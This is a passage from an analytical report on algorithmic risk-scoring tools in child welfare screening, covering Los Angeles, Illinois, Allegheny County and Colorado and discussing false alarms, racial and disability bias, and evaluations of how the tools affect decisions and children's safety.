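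Los Angeles County is large enough to have many more such events. It worked with the software company SAS on a pilot called Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), which scored referrals by the likelihood that a caregiver would kill, nearly kill or severely injure the child. The county already used Structured Decision Making, whose risk form estimates the chance of another referral. In cases between 2012 and 2016 in which a child died, the form had rated 142 children high or very high risk and 112 low or moderate, according to *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017), a report by the head of the county's Office of Child Protection.

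SAS tested AURA on referrals from 2013. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Uncharted Waters*, which quotes the company's final report, says the tool would have flagged about 4,000 referrals, or 11 a day. In 171 of them, a child died, nearly died or was severely injured within six months. These were 76 percent of all such cases.

The other 3,829 flags were false alarms. Nash called their number "extremely high" and warned that they could overwhelm the department. He also objected that SAS kept its method secret, so nobody outside the company could see how the tool weighed a family's records. The county dropped the project. It has since tried a different risk model in three offices, where its analysis included deaths and near-deaths, according to Los Angeles County (2024).

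The data show only that the 3,829 children did not suffer one of these events within six months. Nash described them as "not at risk", but some may have been in serious danger until a caseworker or a relative stepped in.

### A worked example with a rare event

AURA raised many false alarms mainly because the event was rare. According to *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM* in the Chronicle of Social Change, the flagged referrals were the top 10 percent among families who had been referred before, which implies about 40,000 referrals in all. If 171 events were 76 percent of the total, there were about 225 events. The *base rate*, the share of cases in which the event occurs, was therefore about 1 in 178 referrals.

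Of the 39,775 referrals without an event, AURA flagged 3,829, or 9.6 percent. It was therefore right to leave about nine in ten of these families alone. But so many families had no event that even 9.6 percent of them far outnumbered the 171 correct flags. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (c × r) / (c × r + f × (1 − r))

where r is the base rate, c is the share of events that the tool catches, and f is the share of other cases that it flags wrongly. The table keeps AURA's c and f and changes only the base rate. The second row uses the 13 percent of screened-in children in Allegheny County who went into placement, and the third uses that county's rate of about 1 death or near-death per 1,000 records.

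| Event | Events in 40,000 cases | Events caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or severe injury, as in AURA | 225 | 171 | 3,829 | 4 percent |
| An event as common as placement | 5,200 | 3,952 | 3,350 | 54 percent |
| An event as rare as an Act 33 event | 40 | 30 | 3,847 | 0.8 percent |

With the same error rates, a tool's flags can be right more than half the time or less than 1 percent of the time, depending on how common the outcome is. Flags for placement are therefore more often correct partly because placement is common, but they predict a different event from injury or death.

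A more accurate model would help, but its false alarms could still outnumber its correct flags. If a tool caught 95 percent of AURA's events and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other referrals, it would produce 214 correct flags and 398 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of the families it flagged would have no such event.

Whether 4 percent is too low depends on what the agency does after a flag. The families AURA flagged had more than seven times the average rate of death or severe injury. A senior caseworker could reasonably spend an hour rereading each of the 11 files flagged each day, but removing 23 children from home to protect one of them would be very hard to defend.

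### Illinois and the 100 percent scores

Illinois tried a similar target with worse results. Its Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the Florida non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. The tool gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100, which DCFS described as the child's risk of death or severe injury over the next two years.

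Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding from internal data that the program gave more than 4,100 children a probability of death or severe injury within two years of 90 percent or higher. It gave 369 children, all under nine, a probability of 100 percent. If those probabilities had been right, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 would have died or been severely injured. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* reports that 1,750 children died of abuse or neglect in the whole United States in 2016. Severe injuries are more common than deaths, but the scores were still implausible as probabilities.

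Eckerd Connects replied that the scores were never meant as probabilities. A score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and the company said it had corrected the confusing wording on the department's website after someone pointed it out. It added that the 4,100 were less than 3 percent of more than 150,000 cases analyzed over two years. That is a reasonable number for specialists to review, as the company recommended. But caseworkers had seen alerts that appeared to predict thousands of deaths and injuries.

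The tool also missed children such as Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who had no high score when she was found dead in her home in April 2017, after at least ten DCFS investigations. The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme that December, saying it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017).

A few well-known deaths are a poor measure of a model's accuracy, because even a model that finds most of its target events can miss some. AURA, for example, would have missed about a quarter. A fair test would need to count how many of the 4,100 children later came to serious harm, and Eckerd Connects did not give that number in its reply. The company blamed errors in DCFS's data and said the department had acknowledged them. After ending the programme, the department set out to change how it indexed and linked its investigations, and considered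 asking legislators to let it keep records of unproven allegations longer.

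## Race, disability and poverty in the outcomes and the scores

About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but half of the GPS referrals involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Black households also get the county's high-risk label more often than others. The tool may treat these families unfairly, their children may be in more danger on average, or both. Finding out requires tracing the source of the difference in scores, as it does for poor families and parents with disabilities.

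### Three sources of a difference in scores

Children in one group may really come to harm more often. Poverty is more common among Black families, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent studies suggesting that poverty causes maltreatment. In several other studies they cite, the gaps between Black and White children in referrals and foster placements shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers accounted for income. But accounting for income can also hide bias, if callers mistake poverty for neglect. Where harm is more common in one group, an accurate model will give that group higher scores on average.

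People may also report or remove children from one group more readily even when the danger is the same. Racial differences in how doctors diagnose abuse are one example. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues (2026, quoted in Rittenhouse and colleagues) found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that gap, so most of it arose at other stages. A model trained on removals learns from all of these decisions.

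Finally, the county holds more records on some families than on others. A parent who sees a therapist through Medicaid leaves a record in the county's data, while a parent with private insurance usually does not. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues interviewed nine Allegheny call screeners and four supervisors for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Six of the screeners and three of the supervisors said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public systems and too low if they had little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), another study of the county's screeners, raises the concern that relying on such records could disadvantage people for having sought government help.

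Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 percent of children are placed outside the home when a parent has severe depression, and 4 percent when no parent does. The model predicts 10 percent for families whose records show the illness. Among families with no mental health record, a fifth have a severely depressed parent who sees a therapist through private insurance. The records don't show which families these are, so the model predicts 5.2 percent for all families without a record (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4). Two children whose parents have the same illness then get predictions of 10 and 5.2 percent because one parent has private insurance.

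The county says that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without benefits. One supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that poorer families could still score higher because of other records that tend to accompany benefits, such as public mental health or criminal records.

Changing the target outcome might help if removals are biased, and changing the predictors might help if the records cover some groups more fully than others, but neither change would reduce a difference in actual harm.

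### Why equal accuracy does not show fairness

Developers often check a model for bias by testing whether it is equally accurate for each group. For instance, V2's AUC was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children. This test compares scores with placements, so it cannot detect bias in the placements.

Suppose a county investigates 1,000 children from each of two groups. More children in group A are in danger, but officials remove children from group B more readily, so both groups have the same number of removals. A model flags 150 children in each group.

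| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger | 100 | 60 |
| Children removed | 100 | 100 |
| Children flagged | 150 | 150 |
| Flagged children who are removed | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged children who are in danger | 75 | 45 |

The model is equally accurate for both groups when its flags are compared with removals. In each group, 40 percent of the flags are correct, and the model flags 60 percent of the cases that end in removal. When the flags are compared with actual danger, half are correct in group A but only 30 percent in group B. The county has no record of danger, so it could run only the first test, which the model passes.

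The same problem affects the placement rates for V1. Among children who scored 20, about 50 percent of Black children and 30 percent of White children went into care. The tool may have underestimated the danger to Black children, or officials may have removed them more readily than White children. Hospital records give some reason to suspect the second explanation, since V2's high-risk label was less closely related to later injuries among Black children than among others. That evidence is indirect, because the two groups may also differ in how often they use the hospital.

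### What the audit found about the predictors

The ACLU carried out its audit with the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Besides the household labels, the auditors examined which records raise a family's score and which families have those records. They focused especially on what they call "ever-in" predictors, which record whether a person has ever been in a particular county or state system. The table shows how many referrals from 2010 to 2014 involved at least one person with such a history.

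| Recorded history | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27 percent | 9 percent |
| Ever in the Allegheny County Jail | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| Ever eligible for a public benefits programme | 97 percent | 80 percent |

A jail record counts even without a conviction, and Medicaid eligibility counts even if the person never used Medicaid. V2 dropped some of V1's benefits predictors but, according to the ACLU, not all of them. Because the county uses the highest score in the household, each additional person on a referral is another person whose jail or benefits record could raise it.

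The auditors then retrained the model without certain predictors. Leaving out juvenile probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and so did leaving out the ever-in predictors. Leaving out both sets and the behavioural health records lowered it by less than 0.01. The auditors argue that including a predictor that adds so little accuracy and affects Black households so disproportionately is a policy choice, although the county presented it as a technical one.

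That is a good reason to ask the county to justify the ever-in predictors, but removing them would narrow the racial gap only slightly. On referrals with five or more people, V2 recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the ever-in predictors, the gap was still 15.6 points. The remaining predictors presumably contain much of the same information, which would also explain why the AUC barely changed.

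The effect on a particular family can be larger. V2 used three behavioural health predictors, one of which recorded whether the alleged perpetrator had any history with the county's mental health or addiction services. The auditors found pairs of people whose records differed only in this predictor, and the person with the history scored up to 3 points higher. That could move a child from 15 to 18, a score at which the county investigates by default.

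The county has said it wants to "make decisions based on as much information as possible", and its screeners could already look up most of these records before the tool existed. A screener who finds a 20-year-old jail record can consider how old it is and what it was for, but an ever-in predictor has the same value whether the person left jail last month or 20 years ago. Parents can do nothing to change that value.

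### If staff had followed the scores alone

Cheng and colleagues compared the screening decisions that staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on V1 scores alone. The policy would have screened in every child on a referral that scored 15 or more, V1's high-risk range. It would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children screened in, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

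The county later told the researchers that there were errors in the data, including some in the numbers that identified each child. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with corrected records in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found a similar pattern:

| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
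|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 50.5 percent | 42.7 percent | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 50.2 percent | 43.1 percent | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical, same period) | 67.9 percent | 50.0 percent | 17.9 |

The 17.9-point gap depends partly on the cut-off of 15. On the corrected data, that cut-off would have screened in 58 percent of all children, while staff screened in about 47 percent of the Black and White children. V1's much stricter "mandatory" threshold would have screened in 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of White children, a gap of 11.7 points. Cheng and colleagues tried every cut-off from 10 to 20 on the original data, and the gap was always wider than the one staff produced.

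Until December 2017, a software error caused the tool to show screeners the wrong score for some referrals. The researchers used corrected scores, so some decisions that appear to go against the tool may have followed the score screeners saw.

The correction also reversed one of the original findings. The score alone had seemed 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff, measured by later placements and re-referrals, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was more accurate.

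In interviews, most of the staff who discussed race said that they did not base decisions on it. They discounted high scores that they thought came mainly from a family's contact with public services. Black families tend to have more such contact, so this may be how staff narrowed the gap. In one case the researchers observed, a family had scored 20 after more than 50 contacts with public behavioural health services. The caseworker wanted to screen the referral out because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing.

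Five caseworkers also said they took account of racial bias among the people who make reports. One described a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had spent five years trying to get him to come in. The caseworker believed the dentist would have reported the family if the boy had not been White. These interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the last decisions in the data and under a later version of the tool, so they offer a plausible explanation rather than a record of what staff thought at the time.

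### Before and after the tool arrived

The before-and-after comparison by Rittenhouse and colleagues covered 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. The researchers counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child.

Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in referrals involving Black children than those involving only White children. Afterwards, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Some of the original gap may have reflected real differences in risk, so the researchers also compared referrals with the same V3 score (calculated retrospectively for older referrals) and similar allegations, callers and children. Among these referrals, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

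The Black-White gap in screen-in rates fell most among referrals that scored 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from 9.2. The county investigates most of these referrals by default. Before the tool, staff had screened out a larger share of high-scoring White families than of high-scoring Black families. The default applied to both groups, and it appears to have raised the screen-in rate especially for White families. The gap also varied less between screeners after the tool was introduced, as one would expect if the default limited their discretion.

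Removals followed the same pattern. Before the tool, a referral involving a Black child was 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this gap fell by 1.9 points. The researchers checked the result against CPS referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score, because another policy that reduced racial gaps throughout the agency should have changed those referrals too. With this comparison, the estimated fall was 1.7 points, but it was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, so the evidence is weaker for removals than for screening.

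The overall effect on screening may also have faded. The gap dropped sharply when the tool came into use and partly rebounded in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted. In their 2023 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues included referrals from 2020 and estimated a fall of only 2.0 points. They left those referrals out of the published version because the pandemic had disrupted the child welfare system.

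The researchers also estimated how much of the gap was unwarranted, meaning that staff treated children with the same potential for future maltreatment differently. They put this unwarranted gap at about 9 to 10 points before the tool was introduced and 6 to 7 points afterwards. However, they used placement within six months among children left at home as a proxy for future maltreatment. If officials remove Black children more readily, some of the Black children the researchers counted as future victims were safe, and the true unwarranted gap is larger than the estimate.

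Two of the three researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, built the tool. They disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. The finding favours their own tool, so a replication by researchers with no stake in it would be useful. Their interests do not make the results wrong, and the paper states its methods and weaknesses openly.

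### How both findings can be true

Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't. The racial gap can be widest when the score decides alone, narrower when staff decide without it, and narrowest when staff use it. The corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues follow this order, at 17.9, 7.8 and 7.1 points.

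This could happen if the score and the staff are wrong in different ways. The score gives weight to public records that staff know how to discount. Staff sometimes screen out White families despite worrying records, and the default rule makes those families harder to screen out.

The studies disagree more about how much the racial gap in screening narrowed. The corrected data show it falling by 0.7 points after the county introduced the tool, compared with 3.3 points in the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. One study counts children and the other counts referrals, and their "before" periods begin five years apart. Together they give good evidence that the tool did not widen the gap, and weaker evidence that it narrowed the gap by as much as a third.

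Other places may not get the same result. In Kentucky, Albright (2019) found that judges responded differently to the same bail risk score depending on the defendant's race, which increased the racial gap in who was released without paying. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no sign that Allegheny's screeners overrode the tool in a way that would add to racial injustice. In the Colorado trial in *Better Together?*, giving workers the score reduced the gap in investigations among low-scoring children. The workers saw the score without a default decision attached, and only 4 percent of the children in contact with the agency were Black.

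### Disability and the Hackney case

In November 2021, Allegheny County removed an eight-month-old girl from her parents, Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities. Lauren Hackney has attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, which affects her memory, and Andrew Hackney has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. The Hackneys had taken their daughter to hospital on their doctor's advice after she began refusing her bottles. She was dehydrated and malnourished, and the parents believe hospital staff reported them. The Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* made the case public in March 2023.

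A social worker asked Andrew Hackney how often he fed his daughter, and he said twice a day. He meant that he fed her twice himself and her mother, grandmother and aunt fed her the other times, but he struggled to explain this. In February 2023 doctors diagnosed the girl with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste, and the family's lawyer said she still had trouble eating in foster care. The county declined to discuss the case, so the public account comes mainly from the family and their lawyers.

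Nobody outside the county knows what score the family received, or whether it affected the case. A hospital's report about a malnourished baby might well have led to an investigation without the tool. But the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, which campaigns against the tool, reports that the family's lawyers allege a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk" (NCCPR, 2026). If the allegation is true, staff broke the county's policy of withholding the score from investigators, and the score could have directly influenced the removal.

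The couple sued on 29 February 2024. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reports that they accused the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors of discriminating against disabled parents so that a non-disabled couple could adopt the child. CYF is the county's Office of Children, Youth and Families. The girl was still in foster care in March 2024, when TribLive reported that her parents could see her only during set visits each week. By early April 2026, according to NCCPR, a federal judge had refused to dismiss the suit, but that decision does not settle whether anyone discriminated.

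The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities or other protected groups. It cited three anonymous sources, and the department declined to comment. In April 2026, NCCPR's author doubted that the inquiry was continuing but did not know.

Over the years, the tool's predictors have included diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and whether anyone in the family received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for disabled people with low incomes. The county defends using such data by saying that disabled children are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect and that disabled parents may need extra support. Traci LaLiberte, a specialist in child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that disabled people are overrepresented in the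 system but that there is no evidence they harm their children more often.

Using placement as the target outcome makes this dispute hard to resolve. A 2012 federal report cited by the Associated Press found that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody at rates as high as 80 percent. In a model trained on removals, a disability record could therefore predict placement very well, even if many of the removed children had been safe at home. The county's argument about support also fits a programme that offers help better than it fits a hotline.

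### What families want, and what they can contest

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that, in earlier research, affected families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some of the proposed uses of these models.

According to the ACLU, community members and others who deal with the AFST raised concerns about racial bias when asked about the tool, and suggested alternatives. They wanted the county to hire and train its workers better, the state to change its child welfare laws, and the agency to build a different relationship with the people it serves. Changing the target outcome from placements to hospital injuries might make the model more valid, but it would not address these requests.

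Officials also disagree about how much of a family's past should count. Charity Chandler-Cole, a member of the Los Angeles County Commission for Children and Families, entered foster care as a teenager after she was arrested for shoplifting underwear for her younger sister. Years later, social workers came to her home because someone had claimed that a grand piano was thrown at her nephew, although she did not own one. She told the Associated Press that her county's tool could still count both episodes against her. Her fellow commissioner Wendy Garen believes "more is better" when it comes to data.

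A family in Allegheny County has little chance to correct a mistake. According to the ACLU, many families do not know the tool exists. Officials would not tell the Hackneys their score even while the family was fighting in court for their daughter. Call screeners can override a score, but they do not see the exact values behind it and have to guess why it is high. Families may be unable to keep their records out of the county's databases. The Hello Baby programme, by contrast, tells mothers about its model and lets them opt out.

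Suppose the county's records wrongly show that a father spent three months in jail last year, because he has the same name as a man who did. He could easily correct the mistake if he saw the record. But he doesn't see it, and the screener sees only a number or a label for the whole household, so the mistake can raise the family's score each time someone calls to report them.

### Why Oregon and California stopped

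Oregon's Department of Human Services built a screening model inspired by Allegheny's. Unlike the AFST, it included the child's race as a predictor, and the department applied a "fairness correction" to the scores to reduce racial bias. The department dropped the tool over equity concerns in June 2022, two months after an Associated Press investigation into possible racial bias in such models. California's Department of Social Services gave up its plan for a predictive tool partly because of similar concerns, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

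Both states acted on concerns that a model might harm Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that such concerns should not automatically rule out a model, since the AFST appears to have reduced the racial gap. They also warn other places not to expect the same result without testing for it, because much of the improvement came from Allegheny's default rule for high scores.

Counties in California still used their own models after the state's decision. When the AFST's developers built one for Los Angeles County, they left out criminal history and ZIP codes because residents feared that the tool would entrench racial bias. The developers continued to use such information in Allegheny County, and when the Associated Press asked about the difference, they referred its reporters to their published methods.

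## Whether the scores improve decisions and children's safety

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites, as a reason for introducing the AFST, an analysis showing that before August 2016 staff screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The county presents both figures as signs of poor decisions, but a screen-out is a mistake only if an investigation would have left the child better off, which a risk score does not estimate.

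### Danger and the benefit of an investigation

The benefit of investigating a report is the child's chance of harm if the agency screens it out minus the chance of harm if the agency screens it in. This table uses invented figures for 300 children. Suppose the agency has enough staff to investigate 100 of them.

| Group of 100 children | Harmed if all are screened out | Harmed if all are screened in | Children protected |
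|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Middle scores | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Lowest scores | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The scores rank the groups correctly by danger, but investigating the middle group protects seven children, compared with two in the top group. The highest-scoring children might gain little because most of them already have a caseworker. In another county, the highest-scoring children might gain the most, even though the model's AUC could be the same in both places.

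No agency can fill in this table from its records, because each child has only one of the two outcomes. An experiment compares groups instead. If chance determines which families' scores the staff can see, the two groups start out alike, and a later difference in injuries that is too large to be a coincidence must come from showing the scores.

### The first Stanford evaluation

Allegheny County's evaluations compared children referred before and after the county began using the tool. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomized trial.

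In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), Stanford University researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied about 31,000 children in GPS referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 and about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, such as an open case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days.

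By this measure, screen-ins became more accurate when the county introduced the tool, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Screen-outs may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged 4 to 6. The county stopped requiring field screens for that age group at about the same time, which could explain the change. The share of children screened in had been falling, but it stopped falling. Among 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, the evaluators found no significant change in how consistent they were with one another, although the group may have been too small to reveal a real change.

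Under this definition of accuracy, a decision that helped a family can count as a mistake. Suppose an investigator visits a family, persuades a grandmother to help with childcare and closes the case, and nobody calls again. The evaluation counts the decision to screen in that family as a mistake. The same decision would have counted as accurate if the investigator had done nothing and a neighbour had called again six weeks later. A decision to screen out an injured child would also count as correct if nobody reported the injuries.

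One strength of the measure is that investigators are not supposed to see the score, so a high score should not have persuaded them to open a case. More accurate screen-ins therefore suggest that screeners were choosing more families whom investigators independently thought needed attention, but they do not show that fewer children were injured.

### The second Stanford evaluation

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared the same period before the tool with October 2019 to March 2021, when the county used a LASSO version. This time they followed children for 180 days and, like Rittenhouse and colleagues, used CPS referrals as a comparison.

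Staff screened in more of the children in GPS referrals, by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because they investigated more of the children under the high-risk protocol. The table shows the estimated changes in later outcomes, in percentage points.

| Event within 180 days | After a GPS screen-in | After a GPS screen-out | After a CPS referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| New referral | −1.2 | −1.4 | No significant fall |
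| New referral that staff screened in | +3.8 | −2.8 | Almost the same rise as after a GPS screen-in |
| New referral that led to services | +2.8 | −2.7 | No significant change |
| Removal from home | −2.7 | Too rare to model | −1.5 |

The evaluators interpret the second and third rows as evidence of accurate sorting, because children whom staff had screened in were more likely to need attention later and those screened out were less likely to. But the tool also scored the later referrals, using many of the same records. A family that scores 19 in January will probably score about 19 in April, and the default will again be to investigate, so the two decisions would agree even if both were wrong.

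The fall in removals is more encouraging. Removals fell by 1.2 points more after GPS screen-ins than after CPS referrals, so a general decline does not easily explain the whole change. Families may have received help sooner, but this explanation is less convincing because the share of investigated GPS cases that the county accepted for service fell by 8 points. Acceptance also fell for CPS cases, so other policies may have been responsible. In its 2024 brief, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls the tool's effect on case openings inconclusive, partly because Rittenhouse and colleagues had found an increase.

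Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policies that came with it, or determine what would have happened without COVID-19. The pandemic covered most of the second period. Teachers and doctors saw fewer children, so a fall in new referrals could mean that fewer people were in a position to notice harm.

### The Colorado trial

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided many of these problems in *Better Together?*, the randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado. The Allegheny department's 2024 brief identifies the county as Larimer. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals.

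Three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. After someone read the caller's account aloud, one worker, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores. The screen showed each child's score for a randomly chosen set of households and no scores for the rest, which the team discussed as usual. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The scores came with no default decision, and workers did not have to use them, but teams wrote them down in at least 73 percent of the discussions where they were available.

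Grimon and Mills compared all the children whose scores were available to the team, whether or not the team looked at them, with all the children whose scores were not. This measures the effect of giving workers access to the tool, which is what a county does when it adopts one.

### The harm index

The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, so a child who moved elsewhere in Colorado stayed in the data. They counted six kinds of visit, starting 30 days after a child entered the trial, to exclude medical care that an investigation had prompted.

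The categories of visit, which could overlap, were urgent or emergency admissions, injuries, emergency visits that earlier care might have prevented, visits related to drugs or alcohol, visits with a diagnosis code for maltreatment, and injuries from assault or self-harm. A preventable visit, such as one for an avoidable asthma attack, may be a sign that a parent has not been giving a child their medicine, but it is weak evidence of neglect by itself.

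To combine the six counts, the researchers put each on a common scale:

standardized count = (child's visits − control group's average) / control group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much each count varies between children. The *harm index* is the average of the six standardized counts, rescaled so that the control group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

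This method gives rare events more weight. Children in the control group averaged 0.012 visits with a maltreatment code and 0.166 visits for injuries. If no child had more than one visit of each kind, the standard deviations would be about 0.11 and 0.37, and one maltreatment visit would add more than three times as much to the index as one injury visit. This weighting is reasonable if a doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment is much stronger evidence of harm than a broken arm, but it comes from how common the visits are rather than from a judgement about how serious they are.

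### Results for children

Access to the tool lowered the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5 times in 100 (p = 0.046). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.1 to almost no change. Children whom judges removed during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than other children, so the improvement was about a ninth of that gap.

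| Kind of hospital visit | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency | 0.543 | −13 percent | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21 percent | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency | 0.137 | −12 percent | 0.335 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44 percent | 0.063 |
| Maltreatment code | 0.012 | −16 percent | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34 percent | 0.142 |

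All six kinds of visit became less common, but no single result meets the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05. The 21 percent fall in injury admissions, to about 13 per 100 children rather than 17, could still be due to chance.

The largest change was among the worst-affected children. Without the tool, 1.5 percent of children ranked in the top 1 percent of the whole trial on the harm index, compared with about 0.6 percent with it (p = 0.004), a difference of about 20 children. These 20 children may account for much of the average effect. A fall of 0.05 standard deviations across some 2,300 children adds up to about 115 standard deviations, and children in the top group scored 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the average. Preventing severe harm to 20 children would be a large achievement, but an estimate that depends on so few children could easily differ in a second trial.

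Several checks support the result. The tool did not significantly change how often children went to hospital overall, so families do not seem to have simply stopped seeking care. For 11 percent of the children in the group with the tool, workers tried to see a score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as the control group, as expected if the scores caused the improvement.

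The trial found no clear effect on re-referrals or removals. It was too small to detect even a sizeable change in removals, but the re-referral result is more surprising. Reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent and reports from schools rose by 7.6 percent, though either change could be due to chance. Anyone who relied on re-referrals to evaluate the tool would have concluded that it made no difference, but the hospital records suggest that children were safer.

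### Why outcomes improved without more investigations

Teams investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they could see the scores, and they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children when they could. Without the tool, teams were about as likely to investigate a high-scoring child as a low-scoring one.

Two things may explain this, even though high-scoring children had more hospital visits for harm. First, the model used only a family's past, while the law required teams to judge the current allegation. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and could not investigate a family with a long history if the caller described nothing that met the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Second, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score in the year before the referral, so another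 investigation might have added little.

The tool seems to have changed which children the teams chose at each level of risk. Among screened-out children, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the tool, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. The agency did not investigate these children, so the index was most likely lower because the teams had become better at recognizing who was safe. Among screened-in children, investigators recorded injuries for about 11 percent when the team had seen the scores and 6 percent when it had not. Investigators did not have the tool, so they probably did not look harder because of a high score.

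The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With the tool, teams were somewhat more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the allegation to the family's history. Nearly all of the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers effort in piecing together old records, so they could focus more on what had changed in the family. A team that sees a score of 17 might ask whether the caller is describing an old problem or a new one, and investigate only if it is new.

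The researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to think about the family's history. If that explains the result, the choice of target outcome may matter less than it appears to. A model trained to predict injuries might have helped just as much as one trained to predict placement, provided that workers treated its score as a reminder to consider the history rather than an instruction.

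### Weaknesses of the trial

Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit before the trial but did not specify how they would combine them. There were several reasonable ways to do this, and the strength of the result depends on which is used. A simple count of visits in any of the six categories fell by 13 percent (p = 0.100). Since the main result only just meets the 0.05 standard, a reader who prefers the simple count would call the evidence suggestive.

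The follow-up was short, ranging from about 20 months for the first children who entered the trial to three months for the last, because the hospital records ended in June 2022. Children referred in the first year showed a slightly larger fall, of 0.06 standard deviations. The tool became available for every family when the trial ended, so a longer follow-up would no longer compare children with and without it.

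Only about 170 of the children were Black, too few for firm conclusions about them. A coding mistake made some families' chances of getting the tool depend on the number of siblings, and 80 children in the control group had scores available because their households had changed. The researchers adjusted for the first problem and tested the effect of the second, and neither appears to explain the result.

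The trial is part of a research programme led by the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and each household's group assignment. But Grimon and Mills work at other universities and got their outcome data from the state's hospital association, so the developers' interests could not easily have affected what counted as harm. A second trial without the developers' involvement would still be valuable.

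### How workers respond to a score

Douglas County, also in Colorado, ran a trial of its own version of the tool in which only randomly chosen teams could see the scores, and it let researchers record the meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 referrals in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026).

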